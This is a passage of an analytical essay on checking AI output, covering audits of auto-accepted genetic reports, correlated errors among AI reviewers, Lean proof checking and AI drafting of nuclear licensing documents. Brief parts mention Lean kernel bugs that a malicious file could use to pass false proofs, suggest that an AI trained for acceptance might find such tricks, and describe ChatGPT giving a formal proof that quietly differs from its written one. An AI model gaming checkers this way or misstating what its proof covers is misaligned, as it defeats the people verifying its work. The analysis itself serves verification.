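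A 95% target would be useless to the genetics network because its reports are already 95% correct. To show that fewer than 1% of the accepted reports are wrong, the five geneticists would have to review 299 reports from the accepted half, the number calculated earlier, and find none wrong. This would take them about 12 weeks.

If the network could auto-accept 20 reports a week with a 1% error rate, reviewing the other 20 would take 40 hours, leaving ten hours to spare. About 0.7 serious errors a week would get through, compared with 1.1 now.

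The network should spend those ten hours reading five of the accepted reports, chosen at random. Otherwise nobody would look at an accepted report again unless something went wrong, and the rule can stop working when the patient population changes. In simulated groups of liver patients, accuracy on accepted cases fell to about 95% or lower once 20% or more of the patients had the rarer cancer. For this reason, Qiu and colleagues call for hospitals to keep monitoring errors among accepted cases.

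The sample has to include reports with high scores, because a high score means only that the evidence looks sufficient. A report on a patient with an inflamed gallbladder scored 0.85, enough for auto-acceptance, although the model had misread good evidence and diagnosed a milder problem. Auditing five reports a week is also a slow way to detect a rise in errors. If the error rate among accepted reports rose to 5%, geneticists who find 70% of the errors in the reports they audit would take about six weeks on average to find the first one.

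### The limit on what screening can add

If screening is so cheap, a laboratory could generate far more candidates and let the screen pick the best. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, works out a limit on how much this can help. Suppose a screen scores K candidates, of which a share v are worth checking, and experts then check B of them. Whatever rule they use to choose, the information they gain is at most

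B × I × (v + 0.59√(J × K ÷ B)).

I is the information gained from checking one worthwhile candidate. J is the information, in bits, that the screen's result gives about whether a candidate is worthwhile. The part in brackets is an upper limit on the share of expert checks that go to worthwhile candidates. Without a screen, that share is v.

Suppose 2% of candidates are worthwhile and the screen is very weak, with J at 0.001 bits, less than 1% of the uncertainty about each candidate. Experts who check 50 candidates at random find one worthwhile candidate on average. If they use the screen to choose their 50, they can find at most about five from a pool of 1,000 and about nine from a pool of 4,000. Even a poor screen could therefore be valuable, but the pool has to be four times as large to double the number of extra worthwhile candidates found through screening.

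The real gain is often much smaller than the limit. Experts check only the top candidates, so a bigger pool helps only if its best candidates stand out more clearly. You shows that when scores follow a bell curve, the benefit grows very slowly. Going from 100 screened candidates per expert check to 10,000 would increase the benefit by only about half. It grows faster if candidates occasionally get exceptionally high scores that are also reliable. You suggests doubling the pool as a test. If the best few candidates don't noticeably improve, more screening probably isn't worthwhile.

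The model also relies on two assumptions that don't always hold: that expert checks reliably show whether a candidate was worthwhile, and that nobody is trying to fool the screen. The model still helps explain why finding more software vulnerabilities doesn't necessarily help maintainers. If nearly all the findings have a high rating, adding more doesn't make them easier to sort.

### How many errors AI reviewers find

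When AI screens outputs, an expert still makes the final judgement. Whether AI could also make that judgement depends partly on how many errors it can find, and figures for that vary greatly.

*The Verification Bottleneck* states that current AI detects only 21% of errors in manuscripts. This figure appears to come from SPOT, a 2025 benchmark by Guijin Son and colleagues, made up of published papers with errors serious enough to need a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the known errors. Only about 6% of the errors it reported were known ones, so an expert would have had to check roughly 16 reported errors to find each known one.

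The 21% figure is out of date, since newer systems have replaced o3. In Litvak's 2026 test, AI reviewers together caught 93 of 100 planted errors. That result isn't directly comparable with the 21%, because it combines several systems and planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints, which also suggests that AI reviewers have improved a lot, but its detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many mistakes the preprints contain.

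A detection rate also means little without the false alarm rate. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could recognise unsound research proposals, using expert judgements as the reference. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, caught 5.4% of the unsound proposals and approved all the sound ones. With a stricter prompt, it caught 55.6% but also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. If 5% of proposals were unsound, only about one in ten of those flagged with the stricter prompt would be unsound.

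### Judging which research is worthwhile

Some expert judgements have no agreed right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Another human researcher would agree with them an estimated 77% of the time.

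With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored narrowly above chance and that the other leading models' scores were not clearly different from guessing. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs where the two proposals addressed different questions. When both addressed the same question, models may have put too much weight on how directly each proposal answered it.

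Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The benchmark keeps only comparisons in which they were confident after discussion and gave the two proposals clearly different scores. It therefore measures whether AI shares the researchers' firmer preferences, which could be wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

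More capable models have not clearly done better. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026 and reported, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. On the related task of designing experiments, however, Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed the expert baseline by a factor of 2.3 in *TasteVal* (2026), although the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37. AI may already be better than many experts at planning an experiment while still disagreeing with them about which project to fund. Laboratories have little evidence so far to support automating that funding decision.

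### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

The case for AI review is still strong when the alternative is no review. The genetics network leaves 15 reports a week unread, and an AI reviewer could read all of them. It won't get bored when errors are rare, and it can find ones that people miss. OSVerify found a mistake that human readers had overlooked in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years.

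But 12 rounds of AI review, using models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, had also missed the mistake. If those rounds had been independent, 12 misses in a row would have been very unlikely unless each round had only a small chance of catching it. More likely, the mistake was hard for both companies' models in the same way.

Repeating a review with one model has similar limits. When Nie and colleagues increased the number of votes on whole solutions from 16 to 64, the share of invalid research solutions rejected stayed at 35.6%. In Qiu and colleagues' study, running the diagnostic model five times corrected many misreadings of abdominal pain, because the model made those mistakes only some of the time. Repetition didn't help with liver patients whose imaging was missing, for whom the model often gave the same wrong diagnosis each time.

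Different models share errors too. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. The study predates today's models, so the 60% figure may have changed. But if the trend has continued, the best models for checking one another may also be among the most likely to make the same mistakes.

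Approval by several AI reviewers is much weaker evidence that a report is correct if they all miss the same errors. Suppose 5% of genetic reports contain a serious error, and five AI reviewers each find 70% of errors and never raise a false alarm. If their misses are unrelated and all five approve a report, the chance that it is wrong is about one in 7,800. If a fifth of errors are ones that none of the five can detect, and each reviewer independently finds 70% of the rest, the chance is about one in 95. Adding another hundred reviewers with the same limitation would hardly change it.

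This makes an AI reviewer's objections more useful than its approval. If it points out that a report ignores a second variant, a geneticist can check the objection by looking at that variant, often in much less than two hours, regardless of whether other models agree. If it finds nothing wrong, the report is somewhat more likely to be right, but the network shouldn't record it as verified. To rule out a shared mistake, the network needs evidence that doesn't come from a similar model, such as a laboratory test of what the variant does.

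## Proof checkers, tests and measurements that replace expert reading

A laboratory test gives evidence that doesn't depend on anyone reading the report. Mathematicians can get similar evidence from a *proof checker*, a program that confirms each logical step of a formally written proof. Once a proof is written this way, checking it takes very little specialist time, even if it is millions of lines long.

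### How a proof checker works

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author first writes the claim in a formal language, where "a is even" is defined as a = 2k for some whole number k. The author then has to supply every step of the proof. Given a = 2k and b = 2m, this means naming the number k + m and using a rule of arithmetic to show that a + b = 2(k + m).

Lean turns the proof into one long expression and passes it to the *kernel*, a small piece of code that applies a few rules of logic. According to The Indian Express, the method rests on the Curry–Howard correspondence, which treats a claim as a type (a description of what a program must produce) and a proof as a program that produces it. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel checks that every part of the program has the right type, and rejects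 the proof if a step is missing or doesn't fit. It therefore applies the same check whether the proof comes from an unreliable AI system or a famous mathematician.

Lean also lets users add assumptions, including false ones, or skip a step by writing "sorry". Someone checking a proof therefore has Lean list every assumption the proof depends on. The guidelines in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* allow a finished proof to depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

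The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. The release notes for Lean (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin found in July with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious file could use it to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Six days after fixing it, Lean's developers fixed a similar bug that Ramana Kumar had found. That bug worked even against the tool they recommend for checking proofs from people who might be dishonest.

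Independently written kernels give some protection, since two programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake. The first complete alternative to Lean's own kernel, presented in *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), runs 20% to 50% slower than the original. Another checker, nanoda, did not have the bug that Kumar found, but Kumar showed that a single file could exploit that bug and a different one in nanoda at the same time. This would be very unlikely to happen by accident. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted might find such a trick, so it makes sense to check its proofs as carefully as a stranger's.

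### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Put another way, for every number N there is a larger number p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. Here is an invented attempt to state and prove it in Lean:

```
theorem twin_primes :
    ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → (Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)) :=
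  fun N => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero N)⟩
```

The second line means "for every N there is a p such that, *if* p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are prime". The proof in the third line sets p = 0. Zero is never greater than N, so the "if" part is false, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The proof is valid and uses no suspicious assumptions, but it proves nothing about twin primes. Replacing the arrow (→) with the symbol for "and" (∧) would state the real conjecture.

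Someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean therefore has to read the final statement and the definitions behind it, which can be surprising. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, sets 1 ÷ 0 equal to 0, for instance, so a formula can hold in cases a mathematician would call meaningless. The Lean community's guide also warns that anyone can give the name "TheRiemannHypothesis" to a different, complicated statement, or redefine the whole numbers and then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

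This is still far less work than reading the proof, and for famous problems someone can do it in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, written for Mathlib more than a year before anyone had a proof. A tool called comparator can then check a solution against a trusted file that contains the statement but no proof. The person checking also lists the axioms that the solution may use, according to the Lean project's instructions for the tool.

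### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part ½. The function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. Someone who read a line every 30 seconds for 50 hours a week would need about 56 years to finish.

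The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Báo Mới's *AI hỗ trợ giải bài toán 167 năm* (2026) divides the check into four steps:

1. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it.
2. The whole library compiled without errors, and independent runs produced the same exported proof.
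3. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo went through the assumptions and found only the three standard axioms.
4. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published separate results. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), nanoda took about 28 minutes to accept the proof and a checker called con-leche took just over three minutes. Carneiro's checker reached a computing limit on five of the files, but they passed when Sutherland raised the limit. Sutherland also examined whether the theorem could be used to prove statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a good way to catch a mistake in the wording.

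Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the people checking the proof also guarded against malicious code by running the checkers on an inert export, separate from the original source files. The checkers con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed bug. Mathlib's statement of the problem could also contain a mistake, but it is short, old and easy for number theorists to inspect. The result is probably more certain than most theorems that human referees have approved, even though nobody yet fully understands the argument.

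### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October release was much harder to assess, although most of the results were less famous. It contained 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results, and the company published a guide of about 40 pages to go with them. Of the 719 manuscripts left after three withdrawals, 300 (42%) had a main result with a Lean proof. Even at one week each, checking the other 419 would take one specialist about eight years, and no one person knows all the fields involved.

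The three withdrawn manuscripts shared one mistake, a wrong plus or minus sign that invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Lean's kernel would have rejected that step, so these results presumably had no complete Lean proof. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI attributed the discovery of the error to an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts. The revisions to fourteen other manuscripts included repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and an updated citation.

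More errors are likely to turn up. Sutherland expected most of the results to be right or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worried mainly about the proofs without a Lean check. The formal proofs may be unevenly spread. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field, found seven of them relevant and came across only one with a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

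A week before the release, a group of nine mathematicians had published advice on how to do it. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) formed after OpenAI approached some of its members, but it is independent and takes no payment from AI companies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. If they go ahead anyway, AGMAI recommends that they:

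- formalise proofs as far as possible, and state clearly which results they have not formalised;
- supply a file for comparator and data linking the written proof to the formal one;
- publish the prompts, the time taken, the estimated cost and the number of comparable problems the model failed to solve;
- write readable papers that cite earlier work, and deposit them in a repository that no AI company controls;
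- help pay for mathematicians to understand the results, with existing nonprofit institutions deciding who gets the money.

OpenAI followed some of this advice. It gave the number of problems attempted and an estimate of the computing used, but according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, it did not release its prompts or the computing time for each problem. It also put the manuscripts in its own GitHub repository. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought it should have announced the Lean-verified results first. That would have taken OpenAI little effort and let specialists begin with results that were very likely to be true.

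The time needed to formalise a proof is a weaker excuse for not doing it than it used to be. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find a solution for the September result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and another 17 to formalise and verify it. If the other 419 results were no harder to formalise, OpenAI could have formalised them in parallel within days. But the formalised share was still about 42% in late November. Some of these results may need definitions that Mathlib lacks, or the written proofs may have gaps that the model can't fill.

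### When the written proof and the formal proof differ

A Lean proof of a theorem doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the factorised version equals −1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a proof that Lean accepted, but it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead of the one in the written proof.

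Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Another bound has a different form and a different proof in the Lean code. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But a mathematician who wants to use the stronger lemma in other work can't rely on the Lean check and has to verify the written proof.

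This matters because mathematicians often reuse the lemmas and methods in a paper more than its main theorem. It also means that a paper with a formal proof can still contain mistakes like those OSVerify found in OpenAI preprints whose main conclusions held.

Bastounis and colleagues also show that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. That result is about all possible texts, so a mathematician may still be able to compare the written and formal versions of a particular paper. Authors can help by saying what their formal proof covers. The supplement to *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) does this well, stating that the Lean proof follows the written one at some steps and differs at others, so it does not check the written proof.

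### The falling cost of formal proofs

For most of the history of proof checkers, writing the formal proof took far more work than reading the original. Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, with hundreds of pages of argument and extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees could not certify the whole proof. Hales then led a project to formalise it, which took about 20 work-years and produced around 500,000 lines. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, argued from case studies that the human time needed was by then often manageable.

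AI has since cut the labour much further. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines. That is roughly a million lines a day, compared with about 25,000 a year for each person on the Kepler project. AI-written Lean may be much wordier, so the ratio may overstate the gain, but the gain is still very large. The remaining expert work is mostly writing definitions and checking statements, which a specialist can do before any proof exists.

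### Tests, reruns and measurements

Other fields have checks that also work without a specialist reading the whole output, although a pass usually proves less.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Main costs | Errors it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof checker | the formal statement follows from the axioms | writing the formal proof, checking the statement | a statement or definition that differs from what people meant |
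| Software tests | the program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | working out the right answers in advance | failures on other inputs, wrong expected answers |
| Rerunning a calculation | the code and data produce the reported numbers | access to both, computing time | a wrong formula, bad data |
| Repeating it with new code | two separate programs agree | a second programmer | bad data, a misunderstanding that both programmers share |
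| Physical measurement | the object behaved as predicted under these conditions | equipment, materials, waiting | faulty instruments, conditions unlike those of real use |

Tests are easy to run thousands of times, but they are poor at finding rare failures. If a bug appears on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have only a 1% chance of finding it, and an attacker needs only one such input. Tests are also weaker evidence when the same AI system wrote both the program and the tests, because it may have misunderstood the task in the same way both times.

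A proof can cover every input. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translated production cryptographic code into Lean, specified what it should compute and had AI systems write the correctness proofs. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so a mistake by the AI can't make a false theorem pass. People still have to trust the translation and the specification. For example, a proof that an encryption function always returns the right answer wouldn't show that it keeps the key secret, because an attacker may be able to work out the key from how long the function takes to run.

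In the genetics network, rerunning the software that finds variants would catch a variant that the AI invented, but not a swapped blood sample, because the rerun would use the wrong person's DNA again. Taking a second sample would catch the swap, but it costs more and the patient has to come back.

A laboratory measurement could save the geneticists far more time. Suppose a test could show whether each variant damages the protein it affects, and every serious error in the reports was blaming a harmless variant. Suppose also that the test detects damage from 95% of harmful variants but wrongly reports it for 10% of harmless ones. Of the week's 40 reports, 38 are right and two are wrong. The test would find no damage for about 1.9 of the correct reports and 1.8 of the faulty ones. The geneticists could read those 3.7 reports in 7.4 hours. If they still missed 30% of the errors in them, about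 0.7 serious errors a week would get through, compared with 1.1 when they spend 50 hours reading randomly chosen reports.

These figures are optimistic, because many genes have no such test and developing one can take months. A variant can also damage a protein but be unrelated to the patient's illness, and the test would always miss this kind of error.

### Which fields can use such checks

A field can let a machine do the checking only if its members can agree on an exact statement of the claim, preferably before the output arrives. They also need a shared stock of definitions or reference data, which in Lean's case took years of volunteer work. The producer should have to put the output into a checkable form, since otherwise the field will be short of people to formalise it instead of people to read it. The check also has to establish what people will rely on when they act on the output.

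Clinical claims usually fail the first and last of these conditions. No agreed definition would let a program prove that "this variant explains this child's seizures". A hospital could instead assign points for a rare variant and for matching symptoms, and a program could confirm the total, but that would not prove that the variant caused the illness. Somebody would still have to decide how well the symptoms match and whether the points suit an unusual patient.

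Measurement can't fully replace expert reading, because the outcome that would show whether a diagnosis was right may come years later, or only after a treatment that the doctor wouldn't give without the diagnosis. The right treatment also depends on which risks the patient is willing to take.

Regulators face a similar problem when they decide whether a product is safe enough. A program can confirm that a calculated failure rate is below a limit, but people have to choose the limit and judge whether the calculation includes all the important ways the product could fail. Rerunning the calculation won't reveal any that were left out.

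Software can still handle parts of these decisions. It can check that a dose is below the maximum or block an acne drug for a patient who reports being pregnant, although it can't verify the patient's answer.

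## How a shortage of reviewers affects adoption in nuclear licensing and medicine

When software can't check AI output, an institution short of reviewers can wait until one is free or use the output unreviewed because it is cheap. If institutions wait, AI will spread slowly in fields with few experts. The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most kinds of human work), expect many to use the output unreviewed. Nuclear licensing and medicine are good places to test these two predictions because both are short of experts and a missed error in either can kill people.

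### Two costs and four kinds of task

Catalini and colleagues give every task two costs. In the simplified version of their model, tasks run from 0 (easiest for AI) to 1 (hardest), and the cost of automating task i is

c_A(i) = i ÷ K,

where K combines computing power with the knowledge that AI systems can reuse. Firms automate a task when this cost is below w, the wage of a person who could do it. The cost of verifying the result is

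c_H(i) = w × t(i) ÷ S,

where t(i) is how long the truth takes to come out by itself. A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, but an investor in a new company may wait years. S is the reviewer's experience, which lets an expert judge the result without waiting. Firms verify when this cost is below B, the most they are willing to spend on a check.

Suppose it would take 400 hours of following a patient to find out whether a genetic report was right, and a senior geneticist's experience (S) is 200. The geneticist can then judge the report in 400/200 = 2 hours, which costs $200 at $100 an hour. A colleague with half the experience needs four hours, which costs $400 at the same wage. If the hospital will spend at most $300, it can afford to verify the report only while the senior geneticist is there.

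The two costs produce four regimes:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: AI does the work and people check it | Runaway risk zone: AI does the work and nobody checks it adequately |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: people do work that others can check | Pure tacit zone: people do work that others can't easily check |

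Catalini and colleagues expect the runaway risk zone to grow, because K rises with investment in computing while S rises only as fast as people gain experience. Firms use AI in this zone because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the harm. The amount of harmful output is

(1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L,

where L is the volume of AI work, s is the share that people can affordably verify, and τ measures how well the AI does what people intended. If τ is the share of reports without a serious error, the genetics network gets 0.05 × 0.375 × 40, or 0.75 faulty reports a week. The actual figure is about 1.1. The difference comes from errors that the geneticists miss in reports they have read, which the formula leaves out because it treats verified work as reliable.

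Catalini and colleagues' model is theoretical. They did not estimate the costs from data, and they take the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing as given. They also assume that unverified work adds nothing to useful production, and much of the argument about AI in medicine is over this assumption. In the genetics network, for example, about 14 of the 15 unread reports are correct, and some of them could help a patient.

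The first prediction is partly right even in their account, since AI caught on first for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. But Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, notes that AI now writes more code than anyone can read line by line, and that companies often ship it anyway. The predictions differ on what happens to uses that are hard to check, so asking only whether a field has adopted AI isn't enough to decide between them.

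### A licence chapter in a day

In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, an AI tool from the company Everstar, had turned the preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into a 208-page licensing document in one day. A team of people normally takes four to six weeks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, wants safety information in a different form from the department's, so a company moving from a government test site to a commercial plant would need this kind of conversion.

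The document was only chapter 5 of a licence application, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), though FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* calls it a licence application. Gordian drew on and cited documents that specialists had already written. Experts had also written detailed instructions for each section, including routines for the tool to check itself.

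One expert then checked the draft for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure, and described it as what one would expect of a "Revision 0 document", or first draft. Some gaps came from the incomplete preliminary safety analysis. More worryingly, the tool had trouble telling a safety limit from a normal operating range. If a coolant normally runs at 300 degrees and must never exceed 350, a document that confuses the two could present 350 as a normal temperature. Both numbers would appear in the source documents, so a reader who only checked that the citations were real wouldn't notice the error.

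Neither the department nor Nuclear News reports how long this check took, although it matters as much as the drafting time. Suppose the chapter would usually take four people five weeks, or 800 hours. If the expert needed 7.5 minutes a page, the check would take 26 hours and nearly all the saving would remain. If tracing each figure to its source took an hour a page, the check would take 208 hours. That would still save a lot of labour, but one expert working alone would need just over five weeks, so the chapter would be ready no sooner than before. A human draft needs checking too, so a fair comparison would include drafting and checking time for both methods, and nobody has published those totals.

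Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* that the NRC spent over 250,000 staff hours on reactor company NuScale's application and evaluated about two million pages. That averages about 7.5 minutes per page, though reviewers presumably skimmed many pages and spent days on others. If AI saved 800 hours of drafting on each of twenty chapters, the applicant would save 16,000 hours, about 6% of the time the NRC spent on NuScale's application. Faster drafting helps applicants, but it does little to reduce the NRC's workload and may add to it by bringing in more applications.

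In its announcement, the Department of Energy also says that AI could cut both drafting and regulatory review by as much as 50%. That figure comes from a paper in which Sinha Roy and colleagues plan an evaluation and give 50% as a potential saving, not a result.

The plan is sensible. A Microsoft AI tool would write a safety analysis for a test facility in Idaho that already has an approved one. Specialists who did not work on the approved version would score the AI's against it on criteria including accuracy, completeness and time to completion. Department staff would then hold a mock regulatory review. The test is easier than a real application in one respect, because the evaluators would consult the approved document and the people who wrote it when choosing the AI's sources. For a new reactor, working out which calculations matter is a large part of the job.

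### Faster reviews from a smaller regulator

The NRC is losing the people who would judge such documents. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and added 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Many of those who left were senior specialists, and Crowell expected interns and fellows to replace them. The White House has proposed cutting another 196 posts. The NRC is losing experience (S in Catalini and colleagues' model) even faster than headcount, so each check becomes slower or less reliable.

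Meanwhile, the NRC expects a big increase in applications for advanced reactors, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026), an audit for Congress. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), which plays down the losses, quotes further figures from the audit. Staff numbers fell by 480, from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, as about 740 people left and 270 joined. The ratio of departures to hires is lower than in Crowell's count because these figures cover a longer period. The NRC dismissed only four people, and by spring 2026 it was hiring more people than it lost. At 1,800 hours a year each, 480 people could do about three and a half reviews the size of NuScale's annually, but the actual loss of review capacity is smaller because not all of them were reviewers.

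Reviews have nevertheless become faster, though AI is unlikely to be the main reason. In September the NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, in 14 months, compared with an earlier estimate of 36 for the same licence. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, credits AI with shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*), but said in March that most of the agency's AI uses were still pilots (FedScoop, 2026, *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*). A presidential order of May 2025 also requires decisions on new reactors within 18 months, and the NRC says it has changed how it makes licensing decisions.

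One of those changes lets applicants reuse test data and analysis from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC says it will still review every application independently. Repeating a sound fuel test would waste experts' limited time, so the rule could free them for harder questions. But when senators asked how the agency would judge whether the other departments' data were valid, its chairman, Ho Nieh, did not answer directly.

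A review can finish early because the regulator cut pointless paperwork or because it stopped asking difficult questions, so speed doesn't show whether quality held up. Most of the people the auditors interviewed were not worried about safety or delays, but the auditors thought it too soon to assess whether the new methods make up for the lost staff. A better test would be to give the same application, with known faults, to reviewers working under the old and new procedures and count how many faults each group found.

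Nuclear licensing doesn't fit either prediction neatly. A company can't legally build a commercial reactor based on AI output alone. If reviewers run short, the more likely failure is nominal review, in which reviewers approve work without checking it properly. Catalini and colleagues' model can't represent this, because it treats each task as either verified or unverified.

### What nuclear plants use AI for

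Operating plants seem to fit the first prediction better. In The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025), a manager at the Diablo Canyon plant in California estimates that staff spend 15,000 hours a year searching through records and procedures. The plant adopted an AI tool to find and summarise documents, and the manager stressed that it would not make decisions. Trey Lauderdale, whose company Atomic Canyon makes the tool, said he did not want AI running his nuclear power plant. An engineer who opens the document can check a search result quickly, so a wrong result wastes only a few minutes.

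In August 2026 Atomic Canyon and three industry groups offered a similar assistant to all the groups' member plants, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). They are also developing a tool for troubleshooting equipment, whose output would bear more directly on decisions. An engineer can often test a suggested fault directly, but one in a hurry may stop looking once the AI suggests a plausible cause.

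The NRC has modest aims for its own staff's use of AI. Its chief AI officer wants technical reviewers to use it to find relevant information faster, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. That would increase review capacity while leaving the judgement to the reviewers.

Researchers in the field are going further with AI, but they still check its output. Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory told Cowboy State Daily that AI gets 70% to 90% of the way with work such as drafting safety documents, and that the expert has to examine the result and is responsible for it. In the same article, Laura de Sousa Oliveira, a chemist at the University of Wyoming, describes testing AI tools on calculations whose answers her group already knows. This is an easy way to find out whether a tool works on familiar problems, but it gives less assurance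 about a new reactor.

### The argument over AI-written licence documents

Two nuclear safety specialists, Guerra and Khlaaf, think that using AI to draft licensing documents is a mistake even when people check the drafts. In the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), they argue that the purpose of licensing is for the people responsible for a reactor to understand and control its risks, not to produce documents, and that writing the safety case makes those people work through what could go wrong. They also argue that generative AI is too inaccurate for this work and that a very small mistake could cascade into a catastrophe.

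AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a federal ban, but the institute does not oppose nuclear power. In its *Power companies are using AI to build nuclear power plants*, Guerra says that nuclear energy is safe because people spend so long on licensing and on learning from what goes wrong.

The industry responds that there aren't enough engineers to do everything by hand. Lauderdale told Axios that he saw no way to achieve the planned expansion without generative AI. The Department of Energy says that experts design the process and validate the result, and that the tool is good at finding gaps and inconsistencies between source documents that could otherwise be missed in several rounds of human review.

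The accuracy objection is the easier one to settle. Many of the inaccuracy figures that the institute cites come from chatbots, often older ones, answering factual questions, whereas Gordian works from supplied documents. But Gordian's confusion over safety limits is the sort of small, important mistake that Guerra and Khlaaf worry about. The expert presumably caught it by reading a single chapter closely, and a regulator with hundreds of chapters may not be able to give each one that much attention.

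Even if the AI made no mistakes, an engineer who signs a safety case without having worked through it may not understand it well enough to know what to do when the plant behaves unexpectedly. This seems a strong argument against letting AI write the hazard analysis, where the reasoning matters most. It is a much weaker argument against using AI to convert an analysis that engineers have already done into another format, as the March demonstration did. A ban on all generative AI in permitting would stop both uses. A narrower rule could require the applicant's engineers to explain and defend the analysis to the regulator without AI help.

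### Moving some patients up the queue

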